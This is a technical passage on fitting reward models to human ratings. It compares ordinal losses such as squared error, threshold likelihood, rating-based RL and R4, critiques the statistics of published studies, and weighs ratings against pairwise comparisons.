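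A developer considering a new scale can test it on the same items and compare the noise by dividing σ by the number of levels. A σ of 0.8 on seven levels is 11.4% of the scale, which is equivalent to 1.14 levels on a ten-level scale. If the measured σ on ten levels is 1.6, the finer scale has made the raters about 40% noisier, and the developer should drop it.

A pilot of this size can't detect small differences in noise. With 240 pairs, the estimate of σ has a standard error of about 5%, and a noise increase of roughly that size would cancel the gain from going from seven levels to ten. Detecting a 5% difference with 80% probability would take about 3,100 pairs of ratings per scale. Few developers would pay for that many when the same money could buy more ratings of new items. If the pilot shows no clear difference, the scale that people use faster is the better choice.

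## Fitting a reward model to ratings

After collecting ratings, the developer chooses a loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Four losses cover most of the published work. They differ in what they assume about the distances between levels, how they treat items with the same rating, and how much a wrong rating can distort the fit. Five answers rated from 1 to 4 are enough to compare them. The last column of the table shows what a half-trained reward model predicts for each answer.

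| Answer | Rating | Prediction $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 2.3 |
| D | 3 | 3.3 |
| E | 4 | 3.7 |

The model puts B and C in the wrong order, and it puts C and D a full point apart although they have the same rating. For a clip of a robot, $\hat r$ is the sum of the rewards predicted for the steps in the clip.

### Squared error on the level numbers

The squared errors $(y-\hat r)^2$ are 0, 0.25, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.09, and sum to 0.92. This loss treats all steps between levels as equal.

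Training moves the scores of C and D towards 3.0, and a model that could memorise every answer would score both at exactly 3.0. A real reward model gives similar answers similar scores, so C's score ends up near the average rating of answers like it, which is 2.5 if raters give those answers a 2 as often as a 3. The model can recover differences between answers with the same rating only through the ratings of similar answers.

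Now suppose a rater gives D a 1 by mistake. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a rating pulls on the prediction, and it is twice the error. The slope is 4.6 for the mistaken rating and 1.4 for C's correct rating, so the mistaken rating pulls 3.3 times as hard.

### The threshold likelihood

The threshold model gives each level a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rating that the item received. Take cut points at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 and logistic noise with a scale of 0.5. The probability of a rating above level $k$ is then

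$$P(y>k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\hat r - c_k)}}.$$

For C this gives 0.83, 0.40 and 0.08 for the three cut points. The probability of a 3 is 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32, so the loss is 1.15. Training adjusts the cut points along with the reward model, so the levels don't have to be evenly spaced.

A single rating of 3 still pulls the predicted reward towards the middle of its level, as with squared error. The top level has no middle, so the loss on E, which has the top rating, keeps falling as its predicted reward rises. Only lower ratings of similar answers, or a penalty on large rewards, will stop the rise. An unlimited rise is appropriate if the top level includes everything above the last cut point.

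The likelihood is also less sensitive to mistaken ratings, because with this noise no rating can pull with a force above 2, however wrong it is. D's mistaken 1 pulls 1.9 times as hard as C's correct rating.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model for chatbot answers on four levels with a close relative of this loss:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb 1(y>k)\log P(y>k) + \mathbb 1(y\le k)\log\big(1-P(y>k)\big)\Big].$$

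This loss turns each rating into three yes-or-no questions, which ask whether the answer is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The sum treats the three replies as independent although a single rating determines them all, so it isn't the exact likelihood. The difference is small for C, 1.18 against 1.15. It matters more for D's mistaken 1, which counts as a "no" to all three questions, wrongly for the first two. Each "no" pulls the prediction down, and together they pull 3.2 times as hard as C's rating, which is nearly as bad as with squared error.

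Peng and colleagues use the model's expected rating, $1+\sum_k P(y>k)$, as the score. This shrinks differences near the ends of the scale. D and E are 0.4 apart in $\hat r$, but their scores are 3.21 and 3.50. Averaging these scores can favour the wrong policy, for the reasons given earlier about mean ratings, so a developer who wants mean quality should use $\hat r$ instead.

The rating levels came from what users wrote after receiving an answer, not from people filling in a scale. A language model sorted these replies into explicit rejection, error correction, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. In a first sample of 10,000 replies, 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% positive. After dropping the unclear cases, the team had about 186,000 labelled answers.

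The larger of their two models, with 8 billion parameters, picked the better of two answers 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test. The eight baselines, most of them trained on pairwise comparisons, scored between 84.8% and 95.1%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style and length are misleading, the model scored 69.7% and the best baseline scored 62.8%. The models differ in both data and loss, so these results don't show that the loss explains the differences in score.

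A test of the pipeline's data cleaning shows that a small share of wrong labels can do harm. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the pipeline had recorded these refusals as bad answers. Correcting about 572 such labels, 0.3% of the data, raised the smaller model's accuracy on requests it should refuse from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered its accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%. Because the errors all marked correct refusals as bad, they acted as bias, and a loss that tolerates random errors would not have removed them.

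### Class probabilities with moving boundaries

To compute the loss in rating-based reinforcement learning, White and colleagues first rescale the predictions so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. For answers A to E, this gives $u$ = 0, 0.56, 0.48, 0.85 and 1. They then set the boundaries between levels so that each level contains as many items as the rater put there. The rater gave one 1, one 2, two 3s and one 4, so the boundaries are 0.24, 0.52 and 0.93, each halfway between the predictions on either side. The counts match, but B is in level 3 and C is in level 2.

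With boundaries $b_0=0, b_1, \dots, b_K=1$, the probability of level $k$ is

$$Q(k) = \frac{e^{-\kappa(u-b_{k-1})(u-b_k)}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\kappa(u-b_{j-1})(u-b_j)}},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharply the levels are separated. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual rating. At $\kappa=30$, the value in the illustration by White and colleagues, C's rating has a probability of 31%.

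The formula looks unusual, but multiplying out the exponents turns it into something familiar. The term $u^2$ appears in every level and cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{Q(k+1)}{Q(k)} = \kappa\,(b_{k+1}-b_{k-1})(u-b_k).$$

Two neighbouring levels are equally likely at the boundary between them, as at the steps of the Rasch model. The transition is sharper when the two levels are wide. With only two levels, the formula is ordinary logistic regression.

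The lowest level is most probable at $u=0$ and the highest at $u=1$, so the loss pushes the worst and best items outwards and bunches the items in between. White and colleagues describe each level as most probable at its midpoint, and Kharyal and colleagues repeat this when they criticise the method. That description is roughly true of inner levels whose neighbours are about as wide, but not of the lowest and highest levels. White and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not try to separate items with the same rating.

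The loss does not assume that levels are equally spaced, but it also has no independent measure of their spacing, because the boundaries depend on the model's own predictions. One extreme prediction can also shrink the rescaled gaps between the others. If the model predicted 10 for E instead of 3.7, the rescaled gap between B and C would shrink from 0.07 to 0.02.

A slip gives one answer the wrong rating and also moves the boundaries between levels, which can affect other answers. When D gets a 1 by mistake, two of the five answers are rated 1, so level 1's upper boundary rises from 0.24 to 0.52. C now falls into level 1, and the probability of its correct rating drops from 31% to 2%. One slip among thousands of ratings would hardly move a boundary, but some versions of the method recompute the boundaries for each small training batch, where one slip can move them much further.

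*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one such version, with ratings of simulated robots from a model that reads text and images. It replaces the logarithmic loss with the absolute difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual rating. This equals $2(1-Q(y))$, where $Q(y)$ is the probability the reward model gives to the actual rating, so it never exceeds 2. If the reward model considers a rating nearly impossible, such as D's 1, the slope is almost zero and the rating has almost no effect on training. The drawback is that the same happens to a correct rating when the reward model is confidently wrong.

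Luu and colleagues tested this change on three simulated tasks, with three runs each, and it improved on the original method more than anything else they tried. Label smoothing, which treats a fixed share of the ratings as random, did not help on the one task where they tested it. Their ratings came from an automatic rater, and people may make different mistakes, so the size of the gain might be different with human ratings.

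Two other refinements from 2025 used simulated ratings. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) added a squared-error loss to the loss on class probabilities and let training set the weight of each. With 2,000 ratings and ten runs per setting, the combination beat the original method on six tasks, and usually beat either loss alone. Fixed equal weights did nearly as well as learned ones, and slightly better in a few cases. The squared error reintroduces an assumption about the spacing between rating levels. Its target is ln(1 + S/2), where S is the rating summed over the clip's steps. In a clip of 50 steps, levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3, so the gap between levels 0 and 1 is almost five times the gap between levels 1 and 2.

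Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried eight changes to the method's settings. One replaced the exponent with the squared distance to the middle of the level. When all levels are equally wide, the square cancels again and the model is the same. Their results show no consistent gain from this change. Other changes had larger effects. With two rating levels, replacing the network's activation function raised a simulated running robot's return from about 130 to almost 300. Randomly switching off 5% of the network during training raised the walker's return from 673 to 850 with six levels, but lowered the running robot's from 584 to 474 with two.

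These gains are hard to separate from other differences in set-up. In another table, Rose and colleagues also report returns of 912 to 931 for the original formula on the same walker with six levels. They call the work preliminary, and its most useful lesson may be to tune the baseline as carefully as the new method before comparing them.

### Ranking one item from each level

The fourth loss belongs to the method that Kharyal and colleagues call R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL. Each draw takes one item at random from each level, ranks the items by predicted reward and compares the ranks with the ratings:

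$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat R_k - k\big)^2,$$

where $\hat R_k$ is the rank of the item drawn from level $k$. Level 3 contains both C and D, so two draws are possible. If the draw is A, B, C and E, the model ranks C second and B third, and the loss is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If D takes C's place, the order is correct and the loss is 0.

R4 assumes that higher levels are better but makes no assumption about the distances between them. C and D never appear in the same draw, so they can have any rewards above B's and below E's. Minimizing the loss doesn't pull their rewards together or show which of them is better.

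If a rater gives D a 1 by mistake, half the draws include D as the supposed worst answer. In those draws, the model ranks D third and C last, which gives a loss of 2. The loss would still be 2 if the model predicted 3.6 for D instead of 3.3, because only the rank counts. A mistaken rating therefore has a limited effect on the loss in any one draw, though how often it is drawn depends on how many items have the same rating.

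True ranks change only when two items swap places, and then they jump, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 instead uses soft ranks, which change gradually with the predictions. A smoothing parameter controls how far the soft ranks can differ from the true ones. Kharyal and colleagues average over 64 draws in each update to make training more stable.

### What the theorems on R4 guarantee

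The main theorem assumes that the ratings contain no errors, so each level covers its own range of true reward; that the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward; and that the soft ranks equal the true ranks. Under these assumptions, a reward minimises the R4 loss if and only if it places every rated item above all items from lower levels. Kharyal and colleagues call this solution set complete, because it includes every reward that fits the ratings, and minimal, because it includes no others. They also prove that the true reward always belongs to this set but need not minimise the loss of rating-based reinforcement learning. This last result still holds after the correction above, because the older loss is still lower for some positions within a level than for others.

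The set can be very large. In the example, rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for A to E satisfy the theorem, and so do 0, 1, 2, 100 and 101, though the two could train very different policies. A loss that counts the pairs from different levels that are in the wrong order has the same solutions as R4, so the guarantee is not unique to R4. The theorem covers only the rated items, so the reward's accuracy on new ones depends on how well the model generalises.

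A second theorem relaxes the assumption about ranks. The guarantee holds for every reward whose loss is at most $\epsilon^2$, provided that no soft rank is more than $\epsilon$ from the true rank and

$$\epsilon < \frac{\sqrt{2K}-2}{K-2}, \qquad K>2.$$

The limit is 0.45 for three levels and 0.31 for ten. The paper's illustration of soft ranking, which gives ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2, does not meet this limit. As evidence that soft ranks can be exact, Kharyal and colleagues ranked ten lists of random numbers with a smoothing of 0.065, but their experiments used 1.0. The practical evidence is better, since 83% of runs on a simulated pendulum with a smoothing between these values learned the task.

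Error-free ratings are the least realistic assumption. If one person gives a clip a 2 and another gives the same clip a 3, no reward can place it above itself, and the set of solutions in the theorem is empty. An appendix therefore looks at noisy ratings. Let $\mu$ be the average rating that an item would get. The expected loss for that item is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat R - y)^2\big] = (\hat R-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y),$$

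which is smallest when the soft rank equals the average rating. Kharyal and colleagues conclude that R4 recovers the true order as long as the average ratings are in the true order, even if individual ratings often aren't.

The derivation leaves out the random draw, as they say, and this omission can reverse the result. Suppose a robot produces three kinds of clip:

| Kind of clip | Number | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Average |
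|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Steady | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Erratic | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.9 |

If the reward model gives clips of the same kind the same reward, R4 will rank erratic clips highest, even though steady clips are slightly better on average and squared error would rank them above erratic ones. R4 draws one clip from each level, and the only clips in level 3 are two erratic ones. In 64% of draws, it gets a poor clip from level 1, a steady one from level 2 and an erratic one from level 3, and the loss is zero only if erratic clips rank above steady ones. The opposite order doesn't give a lower loss in any draw.

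Drawing items equally from all rating levels gives rare ratings more weight. This is a serious problem when one level is rare and the items in it got there partly by chance. The problem largely disappears when the levels have about the same number of items or the raters are consistent.

Kharyal and colleagues added noise to the pendulum ratings by randomly moving a share of them one level up or down. R4 with 80% of its ratings altered did about as well as rating-based reinforcement learning with 10% altered. This is impressive, but the test was easier than the example because the data set was balanced and the errors were only one level.

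### How R4 performed

The simplest test varies only the loss. Kharyal and colleagues took stored clips of three simulated robots, rated them without error on four or six levels according to the true reward, and used the same number of clips from each level. They fitted a reward model with each loss, trained a robot on that model's rewards, and repeated this five times. The later study with people followed the same plan, so the table includes both.

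| Ratings | Task | R4, final return | Rating-based RL, final return | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Reacher (arm) | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 |
| Simulated | Inverted double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 |
| Simulated | Half-cheetah (runner) | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 |
| Human | Reacher (arm) | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Human | Hopper (one leg) | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

Return is the total true reward in an episode, so higher is better. In the simulated tests, R4 also learned faster on the pendulum ($p$ = 0.002) and the half-cheetah ($p$ = 0.015). The main text gives $p < 0.03$ for an advantage on every task, but the appendix lists no $p$-value below 0.04 for Reacher.

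In a second set of simulations, the robots learned while the ratings came in. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with rating-based reinforcement learning and with three methods that use pairwise comparisons (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA) on six tasks, with five runs each. They report that R4 had significantly higher final returns than all four other methods on four tasks and learned significantly faster on three. The largest gap was on a task where a humanoid had to stand up. R4 reached 537 there, and no other method exceeded 30. On a task where a four-legged robot had to run, rating-based reinforcement learning did slightly better than R4, reaching 467 compared with 451.

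The statistical evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. R4 learned significantly faster than every other method only on the humanoid task, according to the $p$-values in the appendix. The tests of final return seem to count more than five independent results per method. On the walking task, R4 reached a return of 737 (standard deviation 173) and QPA reached 627 (standard deviation 199). Counting each of the five runs once gives a $p$ of about 0.4, but the table lists 0.005.

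Every method had the same number of labels, but each comparison involves two clips, so a person would have had to watch twice as many clips for the comparison methods. R4 still performed better on most tasks, despite the comparison methods' advantage in clips. Ratings had an advantage in information per label, however, because the simulated rater used between 10 and 17 levels and never made a mistake. An error-free choice among ten levels can carry up to 3.3 bits, while a comparison carries at most one.

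Eight people took part in the human study, most with a background in machine learning or a related field. Seven rated 159 clips of Reacher and six rated 115 of Hopper, on scales they chose themselves. The researchers drew 100 of each person's ratings per task and trained five reward models on them. R4 outperformed rating-based reinforcement learning by a large margin on both tasks, and did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

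The participants' instructions ranked typical behaviours from worst to best, which probably made their ratings more consistent than ratings of a quality like helpfulness would be. The study compared only the two rating methods, so R4's advantage over pairwise comparisons is supported only by simulations. The evidence from people on that question comes from the user study by White and colleagues, which the next section covers.

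It is also unclear how much of R4's lead in the human study came from ranking. Some participants put only one clip in a rating level, and the older method performs poorly on such data. Luu and colleagues had published a fix the year before, but Kharyal and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

### Which items to rate

A rating is useful if the developer cannot already predict it and if it would change the reward model. White and colleagues looked for clips whose ratings would be useful by training several reward models on the same data and asking for a rating of the clip on which the models' predictions differed most.

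When choosing items to rate, it is better to pick those where the reward models predict different ratings, not just different rewards. Near the ends of the scale, two models can predict very different rewards but almost the same rating. Suppose the last cut point is 3.5, and one model gives an answer a reward of 6 while another gives it 9. Under the threshold model above, both give the top rating a probability of over 99%, so a rating will not settle which is right. If the predicted rewards are 3 and 4 instead, the probabilities of a top rating are 27% and 73%, and a single rating is informative.

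Kharyal and colleagues used a simpler rule. They took a third of their clips from the 30% of the robot's 50 latest episodes with the highest predicted reward, and two thirds from the rest. This is close to choosing at random, since an episode in the top group is only 1.17 times as likely to be picked as one outside it. Their second rule matters more. Half the time, they took the stretch of the episode with the highest predicted reward. This exposes behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly and that further training would exploit. They also collected more ratings early on than later. R4 did about as well without either strategy on two of three tasks, and using both gave small gains.

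### Repeated ratings or new items

When items are cheap, a second rating of the same item is usually worth less than a first rating of a new one. Suppose a group of similar items has true qualities that scatter around the reward model's best prediction with variance $v$, and the rater's noise has variance $\sigma^2$. If the developer spends $N$ ratings on the group and rates each item $n$ times, the error of the group's average has a variance of

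$$\frac{n\,v+\sigma^2}{N}.$$

For a fixed total number of ratings, the variance of the fitted reward model grows with the number of ratings per item, $n$, so one rating per item is best. With item-to-item scatter of 0.5 levels and rating noise of 0.65 levels, three ratings per item give 74% more variance than one. Discarding 43% of the ratings from the one-per-item design would raise the variance by the same amount.

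The answer changes if the items are expensive to produce, as when a real robot has to perform every clip. If producing an item costs $q$ times as much as rating it once, the best number of ratings per item is about $\sqrt{q\,\sigma^2/v}$. With the same scatter and noise as before and a cost ratio of 10, the best number is four.

Some items need more than one rating in any case. Having raters score some of the same items makes it possible to separate a rater's severity from an item's quality, the pilot needs repeated ratings to measure noise, and each item held back for testing should have several ratings. A developer can reserve a fixed part of the budget for these repeats and spend the rest on new items.

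Collecting ratings from many people probably also helps. Peng and colleagues compared models trained on data sets of equal size, and the model trained on data from ten times as many users was consistently better. But more users also ask more varied questions, so the gain may not come from the variety of opinions.

### Unbalanced levels

Ratings rarely spread evenly over the scale. A robot that has just begun to learn gets almost all low ratings, and a good chatbot gets mostly high ones. This imbalance harms rating-based reinforcement learning most when the method sets the boundaries between rating levels separately for each batch. If 1% of the ratings are in the top level, 53% of batches of 64 items contain none of them, which leaves no data for setting that level's boundary. Luu and colleagues found that the reward model tended to predict the most common level for every item.

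To fix this, they included every level in each batch and gave rare levels more weight, which clearly helped on two of their three tasks. These changes are less necessary for squared error or a threshold model with fixed cut points, because neither recomputes its scale for each batch.

Giving extra weight to rare rating levels also distorts the averages when ratings are noisy. Suppose some clips get a 1 in 90% of ratings and a 3 in 10%, for an average of 1.2. If the developer gives each 3 ten times the weight of a 1, the weighted average is about 2.05, and a reward model trained with squared error will learn to predict that value.

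It is safer to correct the imbalance before rating, by choosing more items that the current model predicts will get rare ratings. This doesn't distort the averages, because the choice depends on the item and not on the rating it receives. If a level is still nearly empty, merging it with a neighbour is especially advisable with R4. A clip that is alone in its level appears in every draw from that level, while each clip in a level of 40 appears in one draw out of 40, so a mistaken rating of the lone clip has 40 times the influence.

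## Choosing between ratings and pairwise comparisons

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on ratings or on pairwise comparisons. Which gives the better reward model depends on how noisy people's judgments are in each format, how long they take, and whether the reward only has to rank items or also has to place them on a scale.

### If both formats are equally noisy

Suppose a rater perceives each item's quality with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in both formats. The difference between two unrounded ratings then has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the pair carries information of $0.50/\sigma^2$ about the difference in quality. In a comparison, the rater perceives the same two qualities but reports only which is higher. This is equivalent to a two-level rating of the difference with the cut point at zero, which keeps 64% of the information, or $0.32/\sigma^2$, if the items are nearly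 equal in quality.

People must compare more accurately than they rate to make up for this loss. Let $\lambda$ be the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison divided by that of the noise in the difference between two ratings. The two methods work equally well when $\lambda^2 = 0.64$, so comparing is better only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.8.

That figure assumes unrounded ratings. Two good/bad ratings do no better than one comparison, even if both items lie exactly at the cut point. Each rating then carries $0.64/\sigma^2$ of information about its own item, and together they carry $0.32/\sigma^2$ about the difference. The table gives the break-even point for other scales, using the shares of information from the section on rating levels.

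| Levels | Break-even $\lambda$, quality spread over 4σ | Break-even $\lambda$, quality spread over 8σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Unrounded | 0.80 | 0.80 |

*Own calculation, for one comparison against two ratings of nearly equal items. Comparing wins if $\lambda$ is below the figure shown.*

With two levels, comparing wins even if it is somewhat noisier than rating. With five levels, a small advantage in accuracy is enough.

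A comparison gives less information about the gap between two items as the gap grows, because the rater nearly always picks the same one. At equal noise, a comparison gives $0.15/\sigma^2$ about a gap of 2σ and $0.05/\sigma^2$ about a gap of 3σ, while two unrounded ratings give $0.50/\sigma^2$ at either gap. This matters if the reward has to recover the size of the gap. If only the order matters, the disadvantage of comparisons hardly changes with the gap. A majority vote needs about 1.6 to 1.7 times as many comparisons as an average needs pairs of ratings to get the order wrong equally rarely.

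So far we have considered each pair in isolation, as with two answers to the same prompt. When many items share one scale, as clips of one robot do, ratings gain another factor of two, because a rating of clip A helps place it relative to every other clip, while comparing A with B places it only relative to B. If the items are nearly equal and the pairs evenly chosen, $n$ comparisons estimate each item with an error variance of about $0.79\,d s^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of items and $s$ is the noise in a comparison. With $n$ unrounded ratings, the variance is $d\sigma^2/n$. At equal noise, $s^2 = 2\sigma^2$, so a comparison is worth 64% of a rating. The rater has to look at two items for each comparison, so per item viewed it is worth only 32%, and comparing breaks even at $\lambda = 0.56$.

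Differences in raters' severity are rarely enough by themselves to make comparisons the better choice, although they are a common argument for them. If different people rate the two items, their difference in severity adds to the error. At equal noise, this makes two unrounded ratings worse than one comparison only if the standard deviation of raters' severity is above 76% of σ. In the video-quality experiments, it was about 52% of σ. Having the same person rate both items removes this error.

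### Why comparing can be more accurate

Pairwise comparisons can be calculated from ratings by checking which of two ratings is higher. Comparisons calculated this way cannot contain more information about the rewards than the ratings do. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which states that no calculation on a set of data can increase the information it contains about an unknown quantity.

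But people who compare two items make a new judgement, with its own noise, rather than rating each item and subtracting. The theorem puts no limit on how small that noise can be. For example, a rater judging two answers to a question about oxygen may be unsure how much scientific detail the question calls for. This uncertainty raises or lowers the perceived quality of both answers together, so it cancels when the rater compares them. If the errors in the two perceived qualities have a correlation above 0.36, a comparison carries more information than two unrounded ratings with independent errors.

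Ratings can also have some of this advantage. A rater who scores both answers in one sitting may apply the same view of the question to each, and the shared error then cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether people compare more accurately than they rate.

### Seven crowdsourcing tasks

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned either to give a number for each item or to pick the item with the larger number from each pair. To compare the two formats, the researchers converted each worker's numbers into comparisons of consecutive items and counted how many were wrong, with a tie as half an error.

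Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so the error for those tasks is the share of answers on which workers disagreed with each other. A year later, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reported the same seven tasks, but several of the figures differ.

| Task | Error in 2014, comparing / scoring | Error in 2015, comparing / scoring | Time in 2015, comparing / scoring | Estimated $\lambda$ |
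|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s | 0.32 |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s | 0.56 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s | 0.73 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s | 0.79 |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s | 0.80 |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s | 0.81 |
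| Quality of taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s | 1.20 |

*The last column is an own estimate from the 2015 errors. It assumes that the gaps between items follow a normal distribution, and other assumptions would change it considerably.*

In the 2014 paper, comparing had a lower error than scoring on all seven tasks. In the 2015 paper, scoring does slightly better on taglines, and comparing loses almost all of its large advantage on distances. The errors in the comparisons with a known answer are identical in both papers, so the data are probably the same and the analysis changed. With about 50 workers per format, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

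Pairwise comparisons clearly do better than ratings on circles and piano notes, and probably on ages, judged against the threshold of 0.80 for unrounded ratings. Spelling, search results and distances are too close to call, and ratings do better on taglines. These estimates don't count the time that comparisons save. In the 2015 figures, the comparison version of a task took between 44% and 73% as long as the rating version.

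The tasks where comparing does best are the least like rating a chatbot. Most people can hear which of two piano notes is higher but don't know the frequency of either in hertz. Judging taglines and search results is closest to the judgements that reward models need, and comparing helps least on those tasks. None of the scoring tasks used a few levels with written descriptions, which would probably have made scoring faster and perhaps more consistent. Pay may also have affected the results, because workers got 20 cents for either version, so those giving numbers earned less per minute and had more reason to hurry.

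Shah and colleagues also tested how well each format recovers the true values from several people's combined answers. In each of 100 trials, they drew five workers from each format, fitted a model to their answers and rescaled the results. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. The two formats were closer for piano notes, at 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores, and for spelling mistakes, at 0.358 and 0.350.

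The result for distances is hard to trust. The order recovered from the scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.085 with the true order, so about 46% of pairs were the wrong way round. This matches the 46% error of single workers in the 2014 paper. But the 2015 paper reports the same coefficient alongside a single-worker error of 20%, and averaging five people who each get 80% of pairs right should not produce a nearly random order. A few extremely large guesses could have dominated the averages. If so, using the median would have recovered much of the information in the scores.

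### What the error bounds can settle

To turn noise into a choice of format, the 2014 paper calculates the minimax error for each: the error of the best possible method on the least favourable set of true qualities. With $n$ unrounded ratings spread evenly over $d$ items, the average squared error per item is exactly $d\sigma^2/n$. For $n$ comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the paper proves only that it lies between two bounds,

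$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d s^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d s^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{s}\right)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{s}\right)\right].$$

Here $B$ is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average. When $B$ is large compared with the noise $s$, some comparisons nearly always have the same outcome, $\kappa$ is small, and the upper bound rises steeply.

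Once there are enough judgements for the bounds to apply, both formats have an error proportional to $d/n$, so neither the number of items nor the size of the budget affects which is better. A small pilot can therefore settle the choice for a large data set, but only if the noise stays the same.

The constants in the bounds are far too loose to determine whether rating or comparing is better. For nearly equal items, $\kappa$ is 1/4, and the bounds allow any multiple of $ds^2/n$ from 0.0002 to 80. If the comparison noise $s$ is below 0.11σ, the bounds prove that comparing is better, and if $s$ is above 71σ, they prove that rating is better. Between these values, they don't settle the question. Equal noise means $s = 1.41\sigma$, which falls in this undecided range.

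The 2015 paper covers a wider class of models, including Bradley–Terry, and gives a sharper condition. Comparing has the lower minimax error if $b_u s^2 < \sigma^2$, and rating does if $b_\ell s^2 > \sigma^2$, where $b_u$ and $b_\ell$ depend only on $B/s$. The upper bound grows more slowly than before as the qualities spread out. However, both factors contain unspecified constants, and Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary to future work. For many nearly equal items, the earlier calculation shows that comparing is better if $0.79\,s^2 < \sigma^2$, or $s < 1.13\sigma$. This boundary is again a noise ratio of 0.80, now for equal numbers of ratings and comparisons.

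A poor choice of pairs can add more error than the choice of format. Shah and colleagues prove that spreading comparisons evenly over all pairs gives the best possible scaling of error with the number of items, and that comparing each item only with its neighbours in a chain gives worse scaling. With 20 nearly equal items and the same number of comparisons, the chain gives seven times the error variance of the even spread, and comparing every item with a single reference item gives roughly twice. They also tested different choices of pairs on three of the tasks, with 140 workers for each task. The even spread did best overall and the chain did worst.

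### What happens when judgements are biased

Averaging removes noise from both ratings and comparisons, so a lasting difference between them would have to come from bias. Ji and colleagues compare the two formats using the rating model described earlier, in which a rater's average rating is a distorted but increasing function of the true reward. In their setting, a system sees a prompt and picks one of a fixed set of answers. It learns from $n$ existing judgements, and its loss is the average true reward it misses by not always picking the best answer.

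| Judgements | Result | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, with some answers rarely rated | Loss can stay constant | Extreme noise, and a number of answers that grows with the data |
| Ratings, with all answers covered and squared rewards | Loss of at least order $n^{-1/4}$ | A rating curve that is flat where the choice is made |
| Comparisons, with the best answer covered | Loss of at most order $n^{-1/2}$ | Choices that follow the true reward without bias |
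| Both formats with the same bias | Ratings need fewer labels if $\sigma^2 \le 4$ | The noise assumed in comparisons |

The constant loss is proved for a cautious method that averages each answer's ratings, subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with fewer ratings, and picks the answer with the highest result. The penalty is meant to stop an answer from winning because of one lucky rating. In the proof, the best answer gets half of the $n$ ratings and $n^2 - 1$ worse answers share the rest, so hardly any of them gets more than one. The noise can take extreme values more often than the penalty allows for, so in at least 20% of data sets a worse answer wins on a single high rating.

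More ratings don't help in this example because the number of answers grows with them. With a fixed set of answers, the averages would settle and the best answer would win. Ratings on a fixed scale also can't have such extreme noise, since a rating between 1 and 5 can be off by at most four. A penalty based on the width of the scale is then enough to stop an answer with a single rating from winning. Ji and colleagues show that the method works again if the developer knows the shape of the noise and adjusts the penalty to it.

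The slow $n^{-1/4}$ rate comes from ratings whose average is the square of the reward. The square is almost flat near zero. If the noise has a fixed size, halving the smallest reward difference the system can detect near zero takes 16 times as many ratings, compared with four times as many for undistorted ratings.

However, the example in the proof does not have this property. It uses rewards of 0.5 and $0.5 + \sigma n^{-1/4}$, and the square is not flat at 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 ratings, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.6 and the average ratings are 0.25 and 0.36. That gap is about ten times its standard error, so the system would almost never pick the wrong answer. The proof relies on a bound that the squared function violates (see the section on rater models). Moving the example near zero would not fix it, because the noise in the paper's model also shrinks there. The slow rate does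 hold for a squared reward with constant noise. In practice, it is a reason to be wary of saturated scales.

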